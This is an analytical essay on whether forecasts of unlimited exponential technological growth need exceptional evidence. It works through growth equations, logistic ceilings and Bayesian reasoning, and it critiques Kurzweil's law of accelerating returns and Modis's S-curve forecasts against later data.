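# Does unlimited exponential growth require exceptional evidence? How physical and economic limits should enter forecasts of technology

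## What a claim of unlimited growth says, and what evidence it would need

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the quantity doubles at fixed intervals. A quantity that doubles every two years rises 32-fold in a decade and about a millionfold in forty years. Some technologies have grown exponentially for decades, and forecasters often predict their future by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that used this method and found that growth curves remain popular. They also note that the forecast is only as good as the choice of curve. Choosing is difficult because curves that later diverge widely can look alike in their early years.

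Some forecasters project growth with no upper limit. Few forecasts depend on what happens over infinite time, so the common objection that nothing grows forever is often irrelevant, even though it is probably true of any physical quantity. Critics also tend to say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but this doesn't count against a forecast until someone says how improbable its claim was to begin with.

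### Three strengths of claim

A person who says that a trend will continue may mean that it will continue for now, through the next doubling or two, that it will continue long enough to reach a level people care about, such as the price at which a new product undercuts an old one, or that it will never end. Each of these claims implies the one before it, so a stronger claim can be no more probable than a weaker one. Evidence that is ample for the next doubling may give very little support for the next thirty.

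Most practical forecasts need only the middle claim. If the ceiling (the highest value the quantity can reach, written K in formulas) is a thousand times higher than the level that matters, the forecast comes true even though growth eventually ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help build their successors, Ord (2026) uses the same reasoning to defend even models that go to infinity. He doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity. Such a model is useful if it fits a substantial stretch of the path better than equally simple models do.

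The claim also has to name a unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale used to rank players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure they have improved exponentially. Some units can even go to infinity without anything strange happening in the world. For example, a machine's mean time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%.

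### One growth law and its exponent

A single formula covers the main kinds of growth without a ceiling. Write x for the quantity and t for time, and let

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here dx/dt is the amount x gains per unit of time, c is a positive constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly the size of x affects its growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^(p−1). The value of p determines whether that rate stays level, rises or falls as x gets larger.

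If p = 1, the rate is c, whatever the size of x. The solution is the exponential x = x₀·e^(ct), where x₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is 0.69/c for as long as the law holds.

If p is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as x rises. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) gives the waiting time as 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and p − 1. A quantity that now grows at 2% a year would reach infinity in 50 years if p = 2, or in 500 years if p = 1.1.

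If p lies between 0 and 1, x still eventually passes every bound, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p = ½, x grows roughly as the square of time. With p = 0, it gains the same amount every year. Growth can therefore be unlimited without being exponential, and arguing that progress will never stop is not enough to establish a fixed doubling time.

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it needs p to be exactly 1. It is very hard to tell from data whether p is exactly 1 or only close to it. Take three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year, with p equal to 0.99, 1 and 1.01. After a century they stand at 7.24, 7.39 and 7.54, and few historical series are accurate enough to separate those numbers. Yet the first quantity's percentage growth rate keeps falling forever, the second's stays at 2%, and the third quantity reaches infinity after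 5,000 years.

An exponential has a value for every future date, but a hyperbolic curve has none after its critical date. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) treats this as the essential difference between the two models. A hyperbolic fit therefore can't serve as a forecast of endless growth, because it implies that something will change before the critical date.

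Rising percentage growth does not always lead to infinity at a finite date, either. Ord shows that dx/dt = x·log(x), which grows slightly faster than the exponential law allows, produces a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially but x stays finite at every date. He also gives the example of a quantity whose monthly growth rate goes from 10% to 20% to 30%. Someone who knew only the power law above would conclude that the growth was hyperbolic, but if the pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows very fast but stays finite.

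### How a ceiling hides in the early data

The simplest curve with a ceiling is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential at rate r. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

Let y be the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the start. At every later date, exactly,

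x/y = 1 − x/K

We can check this by measuring time t from the moment when x is half of K. Then x = K/(1 + e^(−rt)) and y = K·e^(rt), and both sides of the equation equal 1/(1 + e^(rt)). The percentage by which x falls below the early exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. For example, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential. The growth rate falls by the same percentage, so a quantity that first grew at 40% a year still grows at 36% when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

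| Share of the ceiling used | Shortfall from the early exponential | Original doubling times left until the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Measurements of technology are rarely accurate to within 1%, so nobody would notice the gap at 1% of the ceiling. At 10%, an attentive analyst might begin to notice it. Growing from there to half the ceiling, where x is only half of what the exponential predicted, takes about 3.2 of the original doubling times. For a technology that doubles every two years, that gives a little over six years of warning, after growth that may have lasted decades.

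A likelihood ratio measures how weak the early evidence is. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is. Suppose that the true curve is logistic and that someone measures it ten times, once per doubling time, with a random error of about 5% in each measurement. If the last measurement falls at 1% of the ceiling, the series typically favours the logistic curve over the exponential it follows at first by a ratio of about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. If the last measurement falls at 10%, the ratio is about 20, but only if the analyst knew that exponential in advance. In practice, analysts fit the exponential to the same ten points. The fit adjusts the slope to match most of the slowdown, and the ratio drops to about 2.

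A good exponential fit to past data is therefore strong evidence against a nearby ceiling. But it hardly helps distinguish "no ceiling" from "a distant ceiling", which are usually the two claims in dispute.

The logistic curve may even overstate how early a limit becomes visible, because a real process need not slow in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has used. Ord writes the general form as a growth term minus a damping term that starts near zero and catches up at some higher level. If the damping is proportional to the square of the share used, growth at 10% of the ceiling has slowed by only 1%. Other processes slow gradually from early on, which makes the limit visible well in advance.

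Real data show the same weakness when analysts try to date the end of a curve. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted hyperbolic curves to population figures from the year 0 to 1998. They called the direct fits "highly degenerate" because many solutions matched the data about equally well, with errors that differed by a few per cent at most. Curves fixed to reach infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the recent acceleration, and when they let the date vary, one simple fit put it at 2078. Nearly two thousand years of sparse, noisy data left the date uncertain by decades. Ord shows mathematically that, more generally, if the growth law can take forms other than a power of x, no record of returns over a finite period can settle whether a process will run to infinity.

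### The maxim from Hume to Sagan

If past data cannot settle whether growth is unlimited, the dispute depends on how plausible unlimited growth was before anyone looked at the curve. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is about this prior plausibility, and it is much older than the debate about technology.

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), asked when a reasonable person should believe a report of something astonishing. He began from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence." We trust witnesses because experience shows that they are usually right, but when they report something that experience also counts against, we have to weigh one body of experience against the other. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature, and he argued that testimony is enough to establish one only if its falsehood would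 be more miraculous than the event itself.

Hume distinguished miracles from events that are merely unfamiliar. He gave the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince was right to require very strong testimony, since nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid. But the prince had never been anywhere cold, so ice did not contradict his experience, and his disbelief was reasonable but mistaken. A forecaster who has only seen trends end, or has only seen one particular trend continue, is in much the same position.

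The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed the idea mathematically in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He wrote that the more extraordinary an event, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs," and he defined an extraordinary event as one that belongs to a class with very few members among all the possible cases. Drawing the one white ball from an urn of a million balls fits this definition. It is equally improbable to draw the number 475813 from a million numbered tickets, but that draw is not extraordinary because nothing sets the number apart from the others.

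The wording took longer to settle. In *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012), Daniel Loxton found close versions in nineteenth-century religious polemics, including an 1824 attack on Quaker prophetesses, and in newspaper remarks from 1906 and 1911 by Joseph Rinn, a debunker of spirit mediums. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1975 that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The astronomer Carl Sagan made "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), where he disputed claims about levitation and alien visitors, among others.

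Sagan said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he did not define "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that this omission let people use the maxim against anything that offended majority opinion. Deming reads Hume as counting observations, so that a claim is extraordinary only if a very large number of observations contradict it exactly, and novelty is not enough. Billions of falling stones do not make it extraordinary to claim that an aeroplane can fly, because a stone has no engine or wings.

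This objection matters for technology, where every trend is new in some respect. By Deming's standard, endless growth in a new device would not be extraordinary, since nobody has seen that device's growth stop. That standard seems too lenient. Evidence about similar cases is weaker than evidence about identical ones, but it is still evidence, and under Deming's rule we would discard it as soon as one condition changed. His complaint about the word "extraordinary" is fair, though, because the word adds nothing to the argument unless the critic can say how improbable the forecast is and why.

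### The maxim as arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the missing number. In its simplest form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A claim's prior probability is its probability before we count the evidence under discussion. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior. Thorstad (2024) defines the term the same way in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he applies the maxim to forecasts of self-improving AI. Extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio.

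A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, which would be impressive in most settings, raises that probability to about 9%. Reaching 50% takes a ratio of about 1,000, and reaching 95% takes about 19,000. For a claim that starts at 1 in 10, the corresponding ratios are only 9 and 171.

Laplace's calculation about witnesses has the same structure. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says that the white one was drawn. The testimony has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 9 to 999, so the probability that the white ball was drawn is under 1%. With a million balls, one of them white, and an equally honest witness, the probability is about 1 in 100,000.

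In the ten-measurement example, the likelihood ratio between an endless exponential and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling was about 1.03. Multiplying prior odds by 1.03 barely changes them, so the fit gives people almost no reason to change their minds about whether endless growth is likely.

### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and one rough source is the length of the run so far. Laplace worked out that if an event has happened n times in a row, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it happens again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a trend that has kept its pace through 20 doublings, the probability of another is 21/22, or about 95%. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for m more doublings, so the trend has a 68% chance of lasting another 10 and a 51% chance of lasting another 20. As m grows without limit, the probability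 approaches zero.

So the same record supports the claim that growth continues for now, gives even odds that it will last as long again, and gives zero probability to the claim that it never ends. The zero is suspect, however, because it follows from Laplace's assumption that every underlying chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, which puts no weight on a chance of exactly 1. If a forecaster instead assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a trend that cannot fail, twenty successes raise that probability to about 2%, because they are 21 times more probable on that hypothesis than on Laplace's assumption. But the same twenty successes are equally probable if growth has a ceiling beyond the twentieth doubling, so they don't favor unlimited growth over that hypothesis. A long run therefore looks like stronger evidence for unlimited growth than it is when the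 forecaster compares that claim only with a weak rival.

Laplace himself treated the rule as a last resort. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again, but he immediately added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what makes it rise. Knowing the mechanism is better evidence than a count of past cases. It raises the odds of another sunrise, but it can raise or lower the odds that a quantity will keep growing, because growth changes the conditions for further growth. The twenty-first doubling, for example, needs as much new output as all the earlier doublings combined, plus the starting amount.

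Sceptics need a prior as well. The fact that a trend must stop some day gives little support to the forecast that it will stop by 2030. By Laplace's rule, a trend with 20 doublings behind it has a 1 in 22 chance of failing at the next. A forecaster who predicts that failure needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 to reach even odds and about 400 to reach 95%. This is less than a claim of endless growth would need. Evidence that a specific limit is near could be strong enough.

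### Hard limits and binding constraints

A hard limit is a ceiling set by the laws of physics, which no invention can raise. The binding constraint is whatever slows growth first, which is often cost, demand or supply. The speed of light is a hard limit on how fast an airliner can fly, but the binding constraints are fuel costs, noise and the drag near the speed of sound, which keep airliners slower than sound.

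Evidence of a hard limit is very good evidence against endless growth. A forecast that crosses such a limit would require something like a miracle in Hume's sense, a violation of a law of nature. A forecast that only goes beyond all past experience is closer to the ice that Hume's Indian prince refused to believe in because he had never seen water freeze. The speed of light sets one hard limit, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube.

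When the claim is that growth will continue long enough to matter, a hard limit gives only the latest date at which that growth could end. That date is sometimes nearer than people expect, because a ceiling a million times above the present level is only about 20 doublings away. A tenfold error in the estimated ceiling moves the date by only about 3.3 doubling times.

Any of the limits Ord lists for machine intelligence could stop growth far below what physics permits. They range from the limits of reasoning itself and of the resources within reach, to limits specific to today's chips, algorithms or available training data, to flaws in the system that starts the process. A constraint may also slow growth without capping the level it reaches. By Ord's account, a cap on the amount gained per year turns the curve into a straight line, and a cap on the percentage rate turns faster-than-exponential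 growth into an ordinary exponential.

Unlike a hard limit, a binding constraint can be relieved, either by spending money or by substitution, in which a new technology takes over from one that has reached its ceiling, so that a broader measure keeps growing. A forecaster who names a constraint therefore still has to estimate how much removing it would cost and whether anyone has a reason to pay.

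## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known forecast of ever-faster technological growth. His law of accelerating returns holds that the percentage growth rate of technology as a whole keeps rising, which makes growth faster than exponential. He gives a mechanism, a formula for computing and a list of dates, so parts of the law are easier to test than most claims about endless progress.

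### The law from 1999 to 2024

Kurzweil introduced the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He proposed that the rate of change in evolutionary systems, among which he included life and technology, tends to increase exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives his reasoning in more detail. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses, so progress speeds up. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which speeds up progress further. Any one method, which he calls a paradigm, allows exponential growth until its potential runs out, and then another replaces it.

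Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. If the rate doubled exactly every ten years, the total would be about 14,800 years. His figure is higher because he thinks the doubling time is shrinking. But nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress", so this part of the law is hard to check.

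In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity, a change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, would come in 2045. He says that growth rates will stay finite, although the word suggests infinity. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that the shrinking doubling times lead to absurdity if taken literally. If one doubling took 14 years, the next 7 and so on, the intervals would add up to 28 years, after which progress would be infinite. Kurzweil's formula for the growth of computing avoids this because it is a double exponential. Its doubling times eventually shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series with no finite sum.

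*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's main dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claims that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2024 book focuses more on information technologies, which in his account get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In 2001 he said the law applied to all technology.

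### From knowledge to a double exponential

The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and a and b constants. Kurzweil assumes that

V = a·W

dW/dt = b·V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = ab·W, which is the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p with p = 1, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially.

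Computers do help design better computers. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of the next generation's design. But in his model, computing is the only source of new knowledge. The model leaves out the engineers, laboratories and factories that produced nearly all of that knowledge for most of the twentieth century.

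An ordinary exponential did not satisfy Kurzweil because his data seemed to bend upwards. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the century. By his reckoning it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. To explain the acceleration, he added spending on computing, N, which he assumed grows exponentially at a rate g from a starting level N₀:

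dW/dt = b·N·V = ab·N₀·e^(gt)·W

The percentage growth rate is now ab·N₀·e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀·exp[(ab·N₀/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

which is a double exponential. The 2001 essay prints a different formula and calls it a double exponential by mistake. It raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to a multiple of t again. The exponent is therefore proportional to t², and the growth rate rises in a straight line. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a true double exponential.

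### The assumption of constant returns

The result assumes constant returns to knowledge, meaning that twice as much knowledge always gives twice as much computing power, and twice as much computing power always produces knowledge twice as fast. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If a new circuit design doubles a computer's speed and a better algorithm doubles it again, the two together make it four times as fast.

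That is a fair point about how much an innovation is worth once someone has found it, but it leaves out how hard the next one is to find. Suppose that every innovation doubles computing power, and that finding one takes a certain amount of computing. The outcome depends on how that amount changes:

| Computing needed to find each new innovation | Time until the next innovation | Resulting growth of computing power |
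|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halves each time | Reaches infinity at a finite date |
| Doubles each time | Stays the same | Exponential |
| Quadruples each time | Doubles each time | Roughly a straight line |

Growth can therefore stay exponential even as innovations become harder to find, but only if the difficulty of finding them rises exactly as fast as computing power does. Kurzweil gives no evidence that it does.

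If returns diminish, p is less than 1, so percentage growth slows when spending is constant. If spending grows at rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W^p, and the growth rate of knowledge settles at g/(1 − p). Growth is then exponential rather than double exponential, and it stays exponential only as long as spending keeps growing. For example, if p is 0.8 and spending grows by 6% a year, computing power grows by about 30% a year. If spending then levels off, computing power eventually grows only as the fifth power of time.

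Kurzweil's own figures suggest that returns did diminish. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth rate in this formula rises 3.4-fold per century. In Kurzweil's model the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing should have risen by less than a factor of four between 1900 and 2005. But *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Even if the world had spent the equivalent of a billion dollars on calculating machines in 1900, which is surely too high, spending would still have risen a thousandfold. With constant returns, that increase should have produced far more acceleration than he found.

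The 2005 appendix also considers growth laws with p greater than 1, which reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects them because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy are apparently finite. He prefers dW/dt = W + W·log(W), which gives another double exponential. He bases the logarithm on an estimate of how a network's value rises with its number of users. The equation shows that a double exponential can arise in more than one way, but it is not a measurement of how fast knowledge grows. Finite matter and energy would also rule out a double exponential that never ends.

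### One technology after another

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He answers the S-curve objection by describing the growth of computing as a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

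Such a series produces exponential growth overall if each technology raises the ceiling by the same factor and the next one arrives after the same interval. If the gains shrink or the waits lengthen, the overall growth rate falls even though every technology has a successor. Kurzweil's double exponential needs the waits to shorten or the gains to increase.

His evidence for substitution is also weaker than it looks on his chart. The formula covers about 48 doublings during the twentieth century, but those doublings include only four handovers from one technology to another. Laplace's rule for repeated successes gives a 5 in 6 chance that a fifth handover will succeed and a 1 in 2 chance that the next five will all succeed. Those odds may be too high, since Kurzweil chose computing because its handovers had succeeded.

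Kurzweil grants that matter and energy limit computation, but he wrote in 2001 that his models would not approach those limits this century and that the limits would become an issue "within a couple of centuries." His formula gives a much earlier date. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Under Kurzweil's formula, a $1,000 computer would pass that figure around 2090. By 2100, $1,000 would have to buy as much computing as about 40,000 tonnes of matter could perform at Lloyd's limit.

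Ordinary exponential growth fits "a couple of centuries" much better than accelerating growth does. If computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, $1,000 will buy as much computing power as Lloyd's limit allows for one kilogram of matter about 160 years after 2023. That date hardly depends on whether $1,000 bought 10^14 or 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. The limits are therefore distant if growth stays exponential, but much closer if it accelerates as Kurzweil's law requires.

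### What would count against the law

A supporter of the law can explain away most failures. If a technology stalls, the supporter can say that its paradigm has run out, and if nothing replaces it, that the successor is late. If a whole field has never accelerated, the supporter can say that it may not be an information technology. The law is testable only if its supporters specify a quantity, a unit, a date and how long a pause the law allows.

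Kurzweil's formula for computing can be checked against his later figures. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it had when the 2005 book appeared. Over the roughly 18 years to 2023, computing power per dollar therefore doubled every 16 months. His formula gives a rise of about 220,000 times over the same period, with the doubling time falling from 14 months to 11. By his own figures, the actual rise was smaller than the forecast by a factor of about 20, and the doubling was slower than the yearly rate he had reported around 2000.

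An 11,200-fold improvement in 18 years is still extraordinary by the standards of other industries. Exponential growth continued, so anyone who had forecast its imminent end would have been badly wrong. But the figures count against acceleration, which distinguishes Kurzweil's law from an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil also tested the law with predictions about products, which are less informative. He wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear from view, and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas. That did not happen by 2009, but a forecaster can be right about the price of computing and wrong about what people will build with it. A prediction about a product can also come true when the price forecast is wrong, so an AI that matched human abilities in 2029 would not show that the double exponential was right.

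### Chips as evidence for everything else

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the data themselves, arguing in 2003 that even chips had not followed the steady exponential attributed to them, and that writers had stretched Moore's law to cover quantities Moore never discussed. The stated doubling time had also changed. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, recounts that Moore's first version in 1965 had the number of transistors doubling every year, that the Intel executive David House made it 18 months, and that Moore himself changed it to two years in 1975. Over ten years, doubling every year produces 32 times as many transistors as doubling every two years.

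Kurzweil's case, however, rests on computing speed per unit of cost rather than transistor counts. He had already argued in 2001 that this was the best measure because it captures improvements in the design of computers as well as in their chips. The measure is reasonable, and the growth it shows over a century is far too large for disagreements about individual machines to eliminate. Tuomi's objection is stronger against the claim that growth is accelerating. The fall in doubling time from three years to two and then to one depends on which machines Kurzweil plotted and how he compared them, and a modest error at either end of his chart could make steady exponential growth look like acceleration.

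In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) accepts the chip record but questions what it shows about other fields. He points out that Moore's law was a good predictor partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Believers in the Singularity then applied the same curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences, which had no such plan.

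Kurzweil had discussed a version of this objection in 2001, when he quoted an IBM scientist's view that Moore's law was a set of industry expectations and goals. He replied that computing had been getting cheaper since the 1890 US census, long before a chip industry existed to set such goals. This answers the objection for computing, but it doesn't justify extending the curve to other fields, each of which needs its own growth record. Kurzweil offers such records for DNA sequencing, data storage and communications, but they cover only a small part of technology.

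Nordmann's main example shows how hard it is to judge an extrapolation in advance. Brain interfaces let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Some enthusiasts concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann dismissed this as fantastic, because sending each bit took great concentration. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a patient with implanted electrodes could communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The implant decodes the patient's attempts to speak, which removes much of the effort Nordmann had in mind. The enthusiasts were too optimistic, but Nordmann had treated a limit on one method as a limit on all methods.

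He also argued that technology had changed life less in his own lifetime than in his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. This is evidence against a general acceleration, although the comparison depends on which inventions one counts and how much weight one gives each. Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade depends on the same choices.

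### Modis and the tenfold rise

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, argues that all natural growth that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that new S-curves replace old ones, but Modis answers that the series of S-curves also has a ceiling. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves.

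Modis also tries to calculate how much growth remains. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential, the point where growth seems to take off. Modis notes that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. He redefines the knee as the time when growth begins to have a serious impact on society. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15% above it, and he says nobody could confuse the two by then. So if growth still looks exponential at the knee, at least a sevenfold rise remains. His historical examples put the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, and he concludes that roughly a tenfold rise remains.

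The sevenfold figure is a minimum, and an exponential that shows no slowdown could have a ceiling a million times higher. To get a maximum, Modis must also assume that nothing below about 10% of its final size can seriously affect society. He supports this by citing tree seedlings, which are vulnerable to rabbits until they reach about a tenth of their full height. But there is no obvious reason why a technology's effect on society should depend on how far it could still grow.

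Transistor counts have passed the ceiling implied by Modis's forecast. He put the 2012 count at about an eighth of its ceiling. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, so the ceiling would be about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, and its M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023. The count had risen about 30-fold in eleven years, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. Other measures of chip performance did slow, but transistor count, the measure Modis chose, kept growing at close to its old pace.

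Internet use should have been easier to forecast, since the share of people online can't exceed 100%. Modis put the US ceiling at 72%, expected the European Union to stay close to 67%, and thought the rest of the world would level off at 33% within ten years, until better infrastructure allowed a new wave of growth. More than nine in ten Americans and Europeans now use the internet, and about two-thirds of the world's people did by 2024. He was right that internet use follows an S-curve but wrong about where it would level off.

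Modis's forecast for the US economy did somewhat better. He found that a logistic curve fitted the history of inflation-adjusted US output about three times as well as an exponential, and growth had slowed since the decades after the Second World War. But he placed the economy almost at the midpoint of its curve and predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. A logistic curve growing by 2.1% a year at its midpoint in 2013 would have slowed to about 1.6% by 2024. The US economy grew by about 2.8% that year and averaged about 2.4% a year over the whole period.

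Modis also used the lifetimes of Microsoft's Windows operating systems to argue that the technology was past its midpoint. Windows XP had lasted longest, its successors had shorter lives, and he expected the decline to continue until the late 2020s. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years before its successor appeared, about a year longer than XP. In another of his examples, US oil production seemed to be following the late stage of an S-curve until drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 annual output passed its 1970 peak.

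All these forecasts expected growth to stop too early or at too low a level. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an exponential that will eventually end need not end when someone analyses it. Modis's principle that all growth is S-shaped is also about as hard to refute as Kurzweil's law, because anyone can describe an exponential that hasn't slowed as the early part of an S-curve.

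Modis was more successful against the broadest version of acceleration. He had collected 302 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used the data in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis grouped them into 28 major milestones and found that the change each one brought had grown exponentially. If that pattern continued, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later infinite change would have taken place. His logistic fit instead put the next milestone in 2033.

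Change did not become infinite in 2022 or 2023, which refutes the extrapolation. It does not refute Kurzweil's double exponential, because that curve is finite at every date. Modis admitted that some of his sources were weak, and he offered a simpler explanation for the crowding of recent milestones. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so a list of important events will seem to speed up towards the present no matter when someone compiles it.

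### How transport speed stopped rising

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) acknowledges that Kurzweil knows exponentials end, but writes that Kurzweil expects current trends to continue largely unabated until they reach fundamental physical limits. In his view, progress in fields such as transport and energy had already slowed. Aaronson mentions transport only in passing, but it is a strong counterexample because its speed had risen through a long series of new technologies before progress slowed.

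A locomotive reached about 47 km/h in 1829. Aircraft broke the sound barrier in 1947 at about 1,100 km/h, and in 1961 Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 28,000 km/h. Between 1947 and 1961 the human speed record doubled every three years on average. Had that pace continued, people would have reached the speed of light in about 2007. In 1961 the American writer G. Harry Stine extended an accelerating curve that reached the speed of light by 1982. The Apollo 10 astronauts reached nearly 40,000 km/h in 1969, and no crew has gone appreciably faster since.

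Forecasters kept extending the curve long after it had flattened. On his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a talk in which George Whitesides, then head of the space company Virgin Galactic, calculated that a return to regular tenfold increases in speed would bring us to the speed of light by 2060. Kelly noted that the weaknesses of every proposed method were easy to see. Uncrewed probes have gone faster than crewed craft, but NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h in 2024, less than a thousandth of the speed of light, by falling towards the Sun.

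Record-breaking vehicles are one-off projects, so airliners are a better test of a technology that people pay to use. The Douglas DC-3 entered service in 1936 and cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707 managed about 970 km/h in 1958, and Concorde about 2,180 km/h in 1976. Cruising speed had doubled roughly every 15 years for four decades, even as airliners changed from propellers to jets and from subsonic to supersonic flight. A forecaster in 1976 could have extended this trend to about 22,000 km/h by 2026. Airliners now cruise at about 900 km/h, slower than the 707.

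In the 1960s, American planners expected several hundred supersonic airliners to be flying by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Air France and British Airways retired them in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and a fall in demand for air travel.

Drag made supersonic flight expensive from the start. For an aircraft of a given shape at a given height, drag rises with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast takes four times as much energy per kilometre. Flying higher, where the air is thinner, offsets much of this, but shock waves add further drag as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. A large subsonic airliner produces about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, while Concorde at twice the speed of sound produced about 7. Concorde therefore met more than twice as much drag per tonne carried, and burned nearly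 three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747.

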